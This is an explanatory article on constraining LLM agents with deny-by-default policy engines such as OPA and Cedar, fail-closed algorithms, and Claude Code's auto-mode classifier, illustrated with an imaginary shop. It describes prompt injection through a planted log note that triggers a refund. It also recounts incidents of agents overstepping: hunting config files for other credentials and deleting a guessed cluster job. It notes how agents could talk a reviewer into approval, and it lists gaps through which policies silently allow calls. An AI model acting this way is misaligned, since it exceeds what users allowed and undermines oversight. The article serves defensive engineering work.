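# Deny-by-default policy enforcement and tiered autonomy for LLM agents

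## How an agent acts, and where its actions can be stopped

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is an LLM run in a loop, where it carries out a task by choosing and calling tools that can, for example, read files, send emails or move money. Companies now let agents work on live systems, and some have caused harm. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, list cases of emptied inboxes, deleted production databases and attacks on outside infrastructure.

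Deny-by-default policy enforcement and tiered autonomy are two ways of limiting what an agent can do. Deny-by-default enforcement checks each request before it takes effect and refuses any action that no written rule permits. Tiered autonomy sorts actions into tiers: some run on their own, some run and notify a person, some wait for approval, and some never run. Both methods are possible because the model in an agent cannot do anything by itself.

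### One tool call, from request to effect

An imaginary online shop has an operations agent with four tools. `read_logs` returns entries from the shop's software logs. `issue_refund` sends money back to a customer. `restart_service` restarts one of the shop's programs, which may interrupt customers for a minute. `delete_volume` deletes a storage disk and everything on it.

An employee types that the customer on order 4471 paid twice and should get the second payment back. The harness, the ordinary program that passes context to the model and executes its tool calls, sends the model this message and a description of each tool and its arguments. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, in this case `read_logs` with the order number. The harness extracts the name and arguments from the reply, runs the function, adds the log lines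 to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. The logs show the double charge, so the model replies `issue_refund(order_id="4471", amount=38.00)`. The harness forwards this call to the payment system with a credential, the token that proves the caller's right to use the system. The payment system refunds the money, the harness adds a confirmation to the context, and the model writes the employee a closing message.

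Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* describes the same loop and states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model receives a function's description and result, but not its code. AWS's *Why the location of your AI agent is a security decision* likewise states that the model returns text and application code determines whether to act on it. An agent's ability to act therefore comes from the programs and permissions around the model, so engineers can restrict that ability without retraining the model.

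### Where the call can fail

The refund passes five points on its way to the customer, and the shop could have stopped it at any of them.

The earliest place to stop an action is the list of tools. If the shop leaves `delete_volume` off, the model has no description of it and will ordinarily not request it. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, call such a list a "declared capability surface", which replaces the model's guesses about what it can call. A schema, the formal description of a tool's arguments, can further restrict a listed tool, for instance by capping `amount` at $100. *Beyond Training* (2026) includes server-enforced schemas, policy engines and approval of individual actions among the ways to restrict an agent's actions. The list alone is a weak barrier, because a model can emit the name of a function that nobody showed it, and a harness that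 doesn't check the name against the list may run it. A broad tool can also substitute for a missing one. For example, an agent with a command line can delete a volume without `delete_volume`.

The next place to stop an action is the harness. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes hooks in several agent products, including the coding agents Claude Code and Cursor. With these hooks, the harness pauses before a tool call, passes the proposed call to other code and waits for an answer. In Uchibeke's own system, the answer took a median of 53 milliseconds, which is short compared with the time a model usually takes to write a reply. This method assumes that the harness is sound and invokes the hook. It also misses tools that run elsewhere. For example, Anthropic runs web searches and some code on its own servers, and an application normally sees those calls only after they have finished.

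A gateway is a separate service between agents and their tools, where a company can check the calls of many agents at once. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* describes one that inspects calls down to individual parameters, which is necessary to tell a $38 refund from a $3,800 one. Because the gateway runs outside the agent's own process, tampering with the harness does not switch it off, but it can only check traffic routed through it.

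A call that passes the harness and the gateway can still do only what its credential allows. On an employee's laptop, an agent inherits all of that employee's permissions, while on a server it acts under a role that administrators define. AWS notes that in its own service, the role's permissions cover everything the agent does, and the service's settings can't narrow them for a single run. In the shop, an agent that only needed to read a log would also have permission to erase disks. The remedy is to obtain temporary credentials with narrower permissions, with a different set for each tool if necessary, so that the token behind `read_logs` can only read logs. However, a credential that permits refunds usually permits mistaken refunds too.

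Finally, the system that receives a request can refuse it. The payment system can reject any refund larger than the original charge, and the storage system can keep a deleted volume for thirty days before erasing it. These rules apply to every caller, human or machine, however the call arrives. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports that Gee Rittenhouse of AWS, Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute (a security training organisation) and three colleagues similarly want companies to keep unalterable backups in storage that the agent's credentials cannot reach.

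### Four causes, one request

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The first is overeager behaviour, in which the agent tries to finish the user's task but does something the user did not ask for. In one incident Anthropic logged, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens without asking anyone. The second is an honest mistake, in which the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for example by treating a shared resource as a test copy.

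The third is prompt injection, where text planted in material the agent reads steers it away from the user's task. The shop is vulnerable to this through `read_logs`, its most harmless-looking tool. If a customer types instructions into the delivery-notes field, the order software copies them into the log, and `read_logs` brings them into the model's context.

The last cause is a misaligned model, which pursues its own goal. Anthropic wrote in early 2026 that it did not see this in practice, though it tests every model it releases for misalignment. By October, Tiffany and colleagues were citing reports of a "misaligned" agent that took inappropriate actions to fulfil a benign goal, which looks closer to overreach under Anthropic's definitions. The boundaries between the causes are not sharp, so it may be hard to tell which one led to an incident.

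A check on an agent's action can work without knowing why the agent chose it. Suppose the shop's agent is asked to free some disk space and tries to delete the volume that holds the shop's orders. It may have judged that the volume was in the way, mistaken the live volume for a test copy, been directed to it by a planted log line, or had some purpose of its own in destroying the data. The harness receives the same request each time, `delete_volume(volume_id="orders-db")`, and a rule that refuses it prevents the loss. Anthropic concludes that blocking the action is the defence in all four cases. Tiffany and colleagues design for the extreme case, in which an attacker controls the model completely and can make it propose any call. Their check still applies, provided that every call goes through it.

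This kind of check can miss a bad action that looks like a good one. If the planted text requests a $38 refund on a real order, the function name and arguments are all valid. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of a call that sends money, which is correct if the user wants to refund someone but theft if the user wanted a summary of the inbox. They also concede that a user who names the wrong file for deletion will lose it, because the deletion falls within the request. Uchibeke likewise does not cover harmful side effects of actions the policy permits. The check therefore often has to take the task into account, even though it can ignore the model's motive. Much of the disagreement over who should decide is about how much of the task the decider can consider.

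### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a check

The simplest safeguard is to write "never delete a volume" into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness sends ahead of the conversation. But the model receives this instruction as text, in the same context as the employee's message, the log lines and the planted delivery note, and produces its next call from all of them together. If the model tries to delete a volume anyway, there is no code to block the call.

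AWS argues on these grounds that a developer can tell an LLM to respect a boundary, but the LLM can't reliably enforce it. Rittenhouse and Johnson write that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden". Their example is an agent told to show each user only the records that user is cleared to see. They would limit the database query to the user's own permissions, so that the forbidden records never reach the model and it can't reveal them.

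Uchibeke reports a live test with a $5,000 bounty, in which attackers tried to manipulate an agent into taking actions it should have refused. The test logged 4,437 authorisation decisions over 1,151 sessions. Under a permissive policy, which left the decision largely to the model, social engineering succeeded 74.6% of the time. Under a restrictive policy, a comparable but not identical group of attackers made 879 attempts, and none succeeded. Uchibeke's company develops the system tested. The restrictive policy's result also counts only attacks, so a policy that refused every call would have scored just as well. The test is good evidence that persuading a model to take an action doesn't guarantee the action will be carried out, but it doesn't show whether a shop could do its daily work under the restrictive policy.

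Instructions are still worth writing, since they can make the unwanted call rarer. They just cannot be the thing that stops it.

### Principles from older computer security

Computer scientists faced a similar problem in the 1960s and 1970s, when many users began to share one machine and any program on it might be faulty or hostile. Several of their principles apply to agents with little change.

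Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a program starts with no access, and rules state the conditions under which it gets some. Deny by default applies this principle to tool calls. It makes a forgotten rule easier to notice. If the shop forgets to permit `restart_service`, the first restart fails and someone soon reports it. If the shop instead permits everything except a list of forbidden calls, and leaves `delete_volume` off the list, nobody may notice until an agent has deleted a volume. The policy check itself can also break. A system fails closed if it refuses the action when the check breaks or nobody can reach it. Uchibeke's design fails closed unless an operator deliberately changes the setting, and the audit log records the change.

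Least privilege means each program and user has only the permissions their job requires. This limits the damage from any single error and, after an incident, shortens the list of programs investigators must examine. For example, an agent that handles refund queries should have no storage credential.

Complete mediation means that every relevant action passes through the check and no other route leads to the same effect. It has to hold during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation. It also makes stored decisions suspect. For example, if at noon a manager withdraws the agent's right to issue refunds, an approval stored that morning is wrong from then on. With agents, the most likely breach is a second route. The shop may guard `delete_volume` with a careful rule but let `restart_service` accept a free-form start-up command, and an agent can put a deletion in that command.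 Uchibeke cites a similar warning from the chipmaker NVIDIA that once control passes to a subprocess, the application can no longer monitor what happens there.

### Deciding and enforcing

One component can judge a call and another can block it. *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin, 2000) divides these jobs, in network routers that ration bandwidth, between a policy decision point, which makes the decision, and a policy enforcement point, which carries it out. When a message calls for a decision, the enforcement point sends the decision point a request describing the message. The decision point replies, perhaps with material for an error message, and the enforcement point accepts or refuses accordingly. The enforcement point must consult the decision point even when a message contains no policy information, because otherwise a sender could escape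 control by leaving that information out.

In the shop, the enforcement point is the hook in the harness or the gateway. The decision point can be anything that returns an answer, including another model, a person who approves or denies the action, or a policy engine. A policy engine, such as Open Policy Agent or Cedar, is software that takes a description of a proposed action and computes a decision from written rules. The shop can swap one decider for another without rebuilding the enforcement, so it can choose the decider separately. There are three main views on which to choose.

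One view is that fixed rules should decide which calls may run. People write the rules in advance, and a policy engine applies them the same way every time. AWS makes such controls the starting point of agent security because an attacker can't get past them by manipulating the model.

Another approach uses an automated reviewer, a model that decides in place of a person whether a proposed action may run. Anthropic built one for its coding agent because people who must approve every step stop paying attention, and because the reviewer can compare each action with what the user asked for.

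In the third view, a person makes the serious decisions. The agent recommends an action, and its tool call waits as an approval request until someone with authority accepts or refuses it. AWS also takes this view for high-consequence operations, such as payments and changes to valuable production data, but would let routine, low-risk calls run without approval.

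## The case for a policy engine that denies by default

The case for fixed rules starts with distrust of the model. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends treating the model as an untrusted actor and using a layer outside the agent and its tools to allow or deny each tool call. This layer should always give the same answer to the same request, and auditors should be able to check it without studying the application's code.

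AWS favors keeping the rules outside the tools because they are easier to maintain there. A check in a tool's own code is more reliable than a prompt, but in a company with hundreds of tools, these checks are scattered across many teams' services and are hard to review together. A policy engine also gives the same answer to the same request every time, so its rules can be tested. If a rule blocks a $3,800 refund in a test, it will block that request in production too, however persuasive the customer has been. After an incident, investigators can look up which rule allowed the call.

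Rules at the boundary let the agent choose freely among permitted actions. AWS finds two alternatives inadequate. Fixing the agent's steps in advance produces a traditional application with a chat window, without the adaptability the company wanted from an LLM. If a person has to approve every step, the agent is no longer autonomous.

Guidance that the SANS Institute and AWS published in September 2026 takes the same position. Help Net Security reports that the guidance calls default-deny at the tool call the most critical pattern in agent security, and quotes its sentence "The model is never the control." The guidance names Cedar and Open Policy Agent as suitable engines. It is weak independent support for AWS's position, since four of its five authors work at AWS. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* also puts enforcement in the harness and the network.

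Uchibeke sets similar requirements for the Open Agent Passport, a specification for checking tool calls. A decision must involve no random sampling, happen where prompt injection cannot override it, and leave a signed record. Uchibeke sees the gap between what agents can do and what they should do as an authorisation problem, much like the one early web services had before there was a standard for delegating access. Uchibeke's company and AWS both have products to promote, but the engines' behaviour is public and simple enough to trace by hand.

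### How Open Policy Agent reaches a decision

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a free, general-purpose policy engine. Its first code dates from 28 December 2015, and in early 2021 it became a graduated project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts open-source infrastructure software. OPA's creators and many of their colleagues at the company Styra joined Apple in 2025, but the project remains with the foundation under the same governance and licence.

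OPA is only a decision point and never touches a tool. Suppose the shop's agent has just asked to refund $38 on order 4471. The harness describes the call in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data:

```json
{
  "input": {
    "tool": {"name": "issue_refund"},
    "args": {"order_id": "4471", "amount": 38.00},
    "runtimeContext": {"role": "support"}
  }
}
```

The tool's name and arguments come from the model's reply. The role comes from the employee's login, so the model cannot change it.

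OPA also holds background data, which the shop loads separately. Here it might be `{"limits": {"refund_alone": 100}}`, meaning the agent may issue refunds of up to $100 on its own. Rules can refer to this number as `data.limits.refund_alone`, and a manager can raise it without editing any rule.

The rules are in Rego, OPA's own language. A Rego rule has a head, which assigns a value to a name, and a body, which lists the conditions for that assignment. For example, `allow if input.tool.name == "read_logs"` makes `allow` true when the agent tries to call the `read_logs` tool. According to Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language*, all the conditions in one body must hold, but rules with the same name are alternatives, so `allow` is true if any one of their bodies holds.

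The harness queries OPA for the value of a named rule, and OPA returns it as JSON. The value can be a boolean, a number, a list or an object with several fields. If the shop has turned on decision logging, the response includes an identifier that matches an entry in the log.

The same input, data and rules normally produce the same decision. But a Rego rule can read the current time or call an outside service, so its result may change from one evaluation to the next. To reproduce a past decision, investigators need a record of the time or service response the rule used.

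### When no rule applies

Suppose the shop has written only the `read_logs` rule, and the agent calls `delete_volume`. The rule's condition fails, so `allow` is undefined in Rego, meaning that it has no value, not that it is false. A condition that refers to a missing field is also undefined, and so is any comparison with an undefined value, even `!=`.

According to Open Policy Agent's *REST API Reference*, the OPA server then replies with HTTP status 200, the code for success, and an empty object with no `result` field. A harness programmed to "run the tool if the result is true" refuses the deletion, but one programmed to "refuse if the result is false" erases the disk. The two versions behave identically whenever OPA returns true or false, so ordinary testing may not reveal the difference.

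OPA therefore does not deny by default. It is a general tool that people also use to check configuration files and other structured data, and it has no built-in concept of permission. Someone has to specify that a request is denied when no policy rule covers it.

A policy can deny by default with one line, `default allow := false`, which makes `allow` false unless another rule sets it. Open Policy Agent's (OPA's) *Rego Keyword Examples* recommends this for access control, because the caller then gets true or false even if a field is missing from the input. The harness should still refuse anything except an explicit permission, because if a programmer misspells the rule's name in the query, OPA finds no value, not even the default, and returns an empty object instead of true or false.

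### The shop's policy

True and false are not enough for the shop, which wants some calls to wait for a person. Its policy therefore returns an object with one of three decisions. In the syntax of OPA 1.0, it reads:

```rego
package shop.agent

default decision := {"decision": "deny", "reason": "no rule permits this call"}

decision := {"decision": "allow"} if input.tool.name == "read_logs"

decision := {"decision": "allow"} if {
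	input.tool.name == "issue_refund"
	input.args.amount > 0
	input.args.amount <= data.limits.refund_alone
}

decision := {"decision": "requires-approval", "reason": "large refund"} if {
	input.tool.name == "issue_refund"
	input.args.amount > data.limits.refund_alone
}

decision := {"decision": "requires-approval", "reason": "interrupts customers"} if {
	input.tool.name == "restart_service"
}
```

For the $38 refund, OPA evaluates each rule. The rules for `read_logs` and `restart_service` fail because the tool's name doesn't match. The large-refund rule fails because 38 is not more than 100. All three conditions of the small-refund rule hold, so `decision` has exactly one value, and OPA returns it. The table shows this call and three others.

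| Tool call | What OPA finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `read_logs(order_id="4471")` | The log rule holds | allow |
| `issue_refund(order_id="4471", amount=38.00)` | The small-refund rule holds | allow |
| `restart_service(name="checkout")` | The restart rule holds | requires-approval |
| `delete_volume(volume_id="orders-db")` | No rule holds, so the default applies | deny |

The policy denies `delete_volume` because it does not mention that tool, and it would deny a tool that the shop added next month for the same reason. It also denies a refund with no amount, because the missing amount leaves a condition undefined in both refund rules.

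Now suppose that a manager notices customers collecting two refunds on one order. The shop adds a list of refunded orders to the background data, and a rule to go with it:

```rego
decision := {"decision": "requires-approval", "reason": "already refunded"} if {
	input.tool.name == "issue_refund"
	input.args.order_id in data.refunded_orders
}
```

If order 4471 is on the list, a $38 refund satisfies both this rule and the small-refund rule, so `decision` would have to be "allow" and "requires-approval" at once. OPA stops with an error and returns no decision, rather than choosing the stricter value or the later rule. The default doesn't apply, because OPA uses it only when no rule produces a value. A $250 refund on the same order causes the same error, because the two rules that apply both require approval but give different reasons, which OPA treats as different values.

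Such conflicts can stay hidden for a long time. Open Policy Agent's *eval_conflict_error* describes a policy that finds a user's first name in two ways and could work for years until someone's records disagreed. Policy writers can prevent these conflicts by writing conditions that cannot be true at the same time. The shop can add `not input.args.order_id in data.refunded_orders` to the small-refund and large-refund rules, so that neither applies to an order already refunded.

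That remedy can fail because, in Rego, `not` succeeds when the expression after it is undefined as well as when it is false. If the list of refunded orders fails to load, the negated condition holds for every order, and the agent can refund $38 on order 4471 repeatedly. The default of "deny" doesn't stop this because it applies only to calls that match no rule. The shop can prevent the repeat refunds by adding `data.refunded_orders` as a separate condition, which fails if the list is missing.

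### How the surrounding program can lose the default

Even if a policy is correct, the program that queries it can mishandle the result. Vercel, a web-hosting company, publishes the AI SDK, a toolkit for building agents. The SDK's *Policy-Based Tool Approvals* describes a package that connects the toolkit to OPA. The package queries OPA before each tool call the model makes. Depending on the result, it runs the tool, returns a refusal to the model, or pauses until a person responds. The shop's policy follows this package's format.

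If OPA returns no decision, the package marks the call "not-applicable", and the SDK runs it. The sample policy in the documentation explicitly sets "not-applicable" as the default, with a comment on how to deny by default instead. A shop that copied this sample and wrote no rule for `delete_volume` would therefore let the agent delete the orders.

When an error occurs, such as an unreachable OPA server or a faulty compiled policy, the package instead denies the call and gives the error message as the reason. The conflict over order 4471 should end the same way. With the sample's default, the shop's order data is therefore safer when OPA is down than when it is running.

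A missing policy can remove the check. The package includes a helper, `optionalOpaPolicy`, for development machines that may have no policy file. If the helper finds no policy, it installs no check, and the SDK approves every call. In the documented example, the file's location comes from an environment variable that administrators set on each machine. If they forget to set it on a production server, the agent starts normally but runs without the check. The stricter function, `opaPolicy`, makes the program fail at start-up when the file is missing.

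Tools that appear while the agent is running also need a default, because nobody can write a rule for a tool they have not seen. Many agents find tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which servers offer tools to agents. The package's `wrapMcpTools` function sends tools that no rule covers to a person for approval, unless the developer chooses to deny them or, for a fully trusted source, allow them.

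Vercel documents all these behaviours, and each has a use. But they mean a company can run OPA with sensible rules and still allow by default.

### Trying out a policy

Many of these mistakes are easy to find with tests. A Rego test supplies a made-up input and states the expected decision, and the command `opa test` runs it without the agent or the model:

```rego
test_delete_denied if {
	decision.decision == "deny" with input as {
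		"tool": {"name": "delete_volume"},
		"args": {"volume_id": "orders-db"}
	}
}
```

Vercel's own samples need converting first because they leave out the keyword `if`, which Open Policy Agent (OPA) made mandatory in version 1.0. The shop can run such tests whenever someone proposes a change to the policy. These tests check only the rules, so the shop also has to test whether the harness refuses when OPA returns nothing.

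Tests also cover only the calls that somebody thought of. AI SDK's documentation warns that the first version of a policy almost always denies things its author did not mean to deny, and it recommends starting in shadow mode. In this mode, OPA evaluates every real call and the package logs the decision, but the SDK runs the tool regardless. The policy's author reads the calls that would have been refused or held, corrects the rules, and repeats this until the policy would stop only the calls it was meant to stop, then switches enforcement on. AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, has an equivalent setting, `LOG_ONLY`, which AWS's *Policy Overview* recommends for testing.

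Shadow mode is better at finding false blocks than misses. The policy's author reviews the calls that it would have stopped, so the review misses dangerous calls that it would have allowed. The trial also doesn't show how the agent responds to refusals. Once enforcement is on, an agent that cannot restart a service may look for another way to do it. The policy provides no protection during the trial, and in Vercel's package, shadow mode continues until someone explicitly ends it. If nobody remembers to do so, the policy will keep logging refusals without enforcing them.

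A policy can also act earlier, by deciding which tools the model sees. Vercel's package can request a list of permitted tools from OPA and remove the rest from the model's context. If OPA fails at this stage, the model sees no tools. AgentCore evaluates its rules before the arguments are known and hides any tool that the rules would deny whatever the arguments. In the shop, this would hide `delete_volume` but not `issue_refund`, because the decision on a refund depends on the amount. The policy must still check each call, because a model can name a tool it was never shown.

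### Cedar

AWS designed Cedar for authorisation alone, and the language fixes several behaviours that OPA leaves to the author of the rules. Each Cedar policy either permits or forbids requests, which have four parts: the principal (who is asking), the action (what they want to do), the resource (what they want to do it to), and the context (any further details). According to Cedar's documentation, the engine evaluates every policy and returns Deny if any "forbid" policy applies. Otherwise, it returns Allow if any "permit" policy applies. If no policy applies, it returns Deny.

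Cedar denies requests by default, a prohibition always overrides a permission, and the order of the policies doesn't matter. AWS has used automated reasoning to prove that the engine satisfies the default-deny property. Cedar's developers also maintain a formal model of the language in Lean, a system for computer-checked proofs, and test the working engine against it.

AgentCore uses Cedar in a feature called Policy, which became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). When an agent calls a tool through AgentCore's gateway, the gateway turns the call into a Cedar request. The user named in the login token becomes the principal, the tool's name becomes the action, the gateway itself is the resource, and the arguments go into the context. The shop's rules for small refunds might look like this:

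```cedar
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when { context.input.cents > 0 && context.input.cents <= 10000 };

forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___issue_refund",
  resource
)
when { context.input.already_refunded };
```

The amount is in cents because Cedar has no floating-point numbers. If order 4471 has already had a refund, both policies apply to a second request for $38, and Cedar refuses it, whereas the same disagreement between policies stopped OPA with an error.

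Cedar can only allow or deny a request, so it cannot send the second refund to a manager. AWS adds human checkpoints separately, with its workflow service Step Functions. Cedar also cannot look anything up, so other code must check whether the order has already been refunded and add the `already_refunded` field. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which reproduces an AWS walkthrough, uses an interceptor for this, a small program that AgentCore runs before it evaluates the policies.

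If the interceptor fails to add the field, the "forbid" policy refers to something that does not exist, and evaluating it produces an error. Cedar skips policies that produce errors, so the "permit" policy still applies and the agent issues the second refund.

One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023) describes a similar case. A policy forbids connections to an administrative endpoint unless the field `viaAdminNetwork` is true, but the application omits the field when a connection comes from outside the admin network. The policy therefore fails with an error on the connections it was meant to block, and Cedar allows them.

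Cedar's designers considered denying every request when any policy produces an error, but rejected this because an application that ran well on 100 policies could suddenly refuse everything after a mistake in the 101st. Instead, Cedar returns a list of errors with each decision, and the application can choose to refuse the request because of them. For an agent that can delete disks, refusing seems better, since the shop can recover more easily from an hour of refusals than from losing its orders. Policy writers can also avoid the error. The shop could forbid refunds unless `already_refunded` is present and false, and Cedar's validator, which compares policies with a description of the expected fields, can catch policies that use an optional field without checking that it is present.

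Open Policy Agent (OPA) has a similar weakness. Its *OPA Errors Guide* notes that some evaluation mistakes, such as giving a function the wrong type of value, produce an undefined result and no error message. In either engine, the agent usually loses a permission when the rule granting it fails, but a prohibition stops applying when its rule fails. This is a reason to write narrow permissions rather than broad ones limited by prohibitions.

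AWS's main argument for Cedar is that software can analyse its policies mathematically. In one of AWS's examples, a policy permits bulk discounts unless the order includes limited-edition products. An editor adds a condition that limits the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The new policy is longer and looks stricter, but it allows a discount on 73 limited-edition items, which the old version refused. AWS's analysis tool reports that the new version is more permissive. It can also find policies that can never apply and policies that allow every request for some action.

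Neither the analysis nor the proofs can show that a policy matches its author's intent. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes an example in which refunds "are limited to $500 or less", but the policy beneath it requires an amount below 500. A refund of exactly $500 is therefore always wrongly denied.

### One rule that permits everything

The AWS walkthrough that HKU SPACE republished shows how little it takes to reverse Cedar's default. An insurance company has an agent with five tools for querying claims. The company wants to stop policyholders from using one of them, `get_claims_summary`. Because AgentCore denies by default, the walkthrough first adds a baseline policy of this form:

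```cedar
permit (principal, action, resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"claims-gateway");
```

This policy has no conditions on the user or the tool, so every authenticated user can call every tool behind the gateway. A "forbid" policy then blocks `get_claims_summary` for policyholders.

Cedar would still deny a request that matches no policy, but every request to this gateway matches one. If the company connects a sixth tool, every policyholder can use it immediately. Under these two policies, the engine also lets policyholders call `query_login_audit`, one of the original five tools, although the walkthrough lists access to audit logs among the administrators' powers. Other parts of the system might stop that call, since later versions of the design check each user's permitted tools in a database and also filter the data.

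Companies with thousands of tools may prefer a baseline with exceptions because it keeps existing work going and saves them from listing who can use each tool. But this baseline allows by default, even though the audit log will still show a policy engine approving each call. To keep the protection of denying by default, the company would write a separate "permit" policy for each tool or group of tools and name the users who need it. Someone would have to maintain that list, and measurement is needed to find out how much useful activity a tight list blocks.

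The precedence of "forbid" does help in an emergency. AWS's *Common policy patterns* includes an unconditional policy, `forbid(principal, action, resource);`, which stops every tool call through the gateway whatever the other policies permit. An operator can add it without first finding and disabling each permission.

### A fail-closed algorithm

Uchibeke's Open Agent Passport spells out what to refuse at each stage. Every agent carries a "passport", a signed credential that lists its capabilities (the kinds of action it may take) and its limits, such as the most it may spend in one transaction. The rules for each capability are in a "policy pack". When the agent proposes a tool call, the algorithm goes through these steps:

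1. If the passport is not active, deny.
2. If the passport does not list the capability that the call needs, deny.
3. Find the policy pack for that capability. If there is none, deny.
4. If the passport's level of identity verification is lower than the pack requires, deny.
5. Test each rule in the pack. If the condition of any rule is true, deny and give that rule's reason code.
6. If the passport requires approval, escalate the call to a person.
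7. Otherwise, allow.

Every outcome produces a signed log entry. The algorithm reaches "allow" only at the end, so it refuses a call if a passport entry or policy pack is missing. Uchibeke's working version also refuses calls that it cannot evaluate, whereas Cedar would skip the faulty policy. In the live bounty test, 173 of 2,419 refusals were for requests with missing fields or values of the wrong type.

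However, the default changes from deny to allow at step 5. The earlier steps require the agent to have explicit permission, but the rules in step 5 are prohibitions, so a call that triggers none of them passes. Uchibeke's example pack for refunds rejects an amount above the limit, an unsupported currency or an unlisted reason. It checks that the amount is a number but not that it is positive, so a refund of minus $38 would satisfy the pack as printed. The shop's Rego policy rejects that call because its small-refund rule requires an amount above zero.

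The specification includes escalation as step 6, but the reference software does not implement it, so companies that want approval have to build it in their own applications. Uchibeke describes the strictest policy in the bounty test as having zero capabilities and a $0 limit. Under that policy, step 2 alone would refuse every transfer, which helps explain why no attacker succeeded.

The algorithm judges each call alone. An agent with a $100 limit could send $90 ten times, and every call would pass. Uchibeke acknowledges this and plans rules that keep a running total. OPA can already do some of this through Vercel's package, which sends the history of the current run with each call, so a rule can add up earlier refunds or refuse a second irreversible action. An attacker who starts ten separate conversations would escape that count unless the shop also kept a total in OPA's background data.

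### What written rules judge badly

A rule of thumb in AI SDK's documentation is to use a policy when someone can point at a field in the input and write an exact check on it. Amounts, roles, permitted websites and times of day can be checked this way, but an instruction to "block toxic content" can't, because it depends on the meaning of free-form text. Rules for such content tend to search for particular words, which an attacker can avoid.

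Engineers can turn some questions of meaning into fields. To establish whether the customer on order 4471 really paid twice, the harness can fetch the number of charges from the payment system and include it in the input. If the shop's rule instead required the model to supply an argument `charged_twice=true`, it would check only that the model had written those words. AWS distinguishes between these two sources in its discount example. The customer's membership tier comes from a login token that the model cannot alter, while the quantity comes from the model's own call. A rule can keep the quantity within a range, but it cannot verify that the customer ordered that many.

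Other questions have no such field. A rule cannot determine whether an email to a supplier reveals confidential information or whether the employee who said "clear out the old volume" meant this one, and it cannot distinguish the planted $38 refund from a legitimate one. Sending the whole conversation to OPA does not solve this, because a Rego rule can count the messages or search them for a phrase but cannot infer what the employee wanted.

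AWS has begun to use models in policies to fill this gap. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced in June that policies could use the results of Guardrails, a service that checks for prompt injection, harmful content and sensitive data. Guardrails uses classifiers, which are small AI models that sort text into categories. The gateway still enforces the decision, and the policy still gives the same answer for the same classifier result. But that result is a model's estimate, and an attacker can try to change it with carefully chosen text. In its security principles, AWS also expects that specialised agents may one day replace some of the fixed rules if experience shows that they make better decisions.

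## The case for an automated reviewer that judges each action

A policy engine lets the planted $38 refund through because nothing in the call itself is wrong. A colleague who knew the task would stop the refund, since the employee had asked for a summary of yesterday's errors and the agent was about to send someone money. Supporters of an automated reviewer want a second model to compare a risky call with the assigned task before the call runs.

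Permission often depends on facts outside the action. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that may issue a refund while it holds a valid delegation, but must not issue the same refund after someone withdraws that delegation. A policy engine can handle this if the delegation is a field in its input. But employees mostly give permission in ordinary sentences, and *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) notes that users rarely list what is off-limits, so the agent must infer the limits from context. A person could check each inference, but people tire of this, and Anthropic found that Claude Code users accepted 93% of its permission requests.

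Claude Code's auto mode is the fullest public example of an automated reviewer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a middle path between asking a person about every command and skipping the checks. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) made it the default for new sessions on most plans, citing a study in which it stopped far more planted dangerous commands than paid testers did. An October update announced the same default for most of Anthropic's other Claude apps. Anthropic's *Permission modes* states that interactive terminal sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirmed this on 12 November for version 2.1.322. Unattended runs and organisations under a US health-privacy configuration still start in manual mode.

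### How auto mode handles a tool call

Claude Code applies fixed rules before it runs the reviewing model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes deny rules, which block a matching call whatever the user wants, and ask rules, which send it to a person. The classifier can't override either, so a company can keep its fixed rules when it adds auto mode.

Calls that can't change anything, such as file reads and code searches, then run without review. Edits to files in the project folder, apart from certain protected files, also run without review because programmers can inspect and undo them through version control. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands (instructions to the operating system), web requests and calls to outside services.

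Users can also write rules that let particular commands skip the classifier. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these, such as a rule that permits any Python script. A script can do almost anything, so that rule would let the most dangerous calls skip the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model gives a one-word answer, yes to block or no to allow, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it answers no, the call runs. If it answers yes, the model receives the same material with a different final instruction, to reason before deciding, and its second answer is final. Most calls pass the first stage, so few need the second.

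Both stages use a prompt in which companies can edit the lists of trusted infrastructure, actions to block and exceptions, all written in ordinary prose. By default, the classifier treats only the project folder and its connected code repositories as trusted. More than twenty default rules block actions such as mass deletion, disabling logs and sending internal data outside.

The fixed part explains how to interpret an action and the user's consent. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to judge what the script does. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one incident Anthropic logged, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. Under auto mode's rules, the classifier should block that deletion because the job could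 belong to someone else.

### What the classifier does not see

Claude Code gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's prose and the tool results. Anthropic removes the prose because the agent could otherwise talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by writing that the user had approved the action earlier. It removes the tool results because they can contain planted instructions. In the shop, the delivery note with the refund request would reach the agent through `read_logs`, but the classifier would see only the user's request for an error summary followed by a payment.

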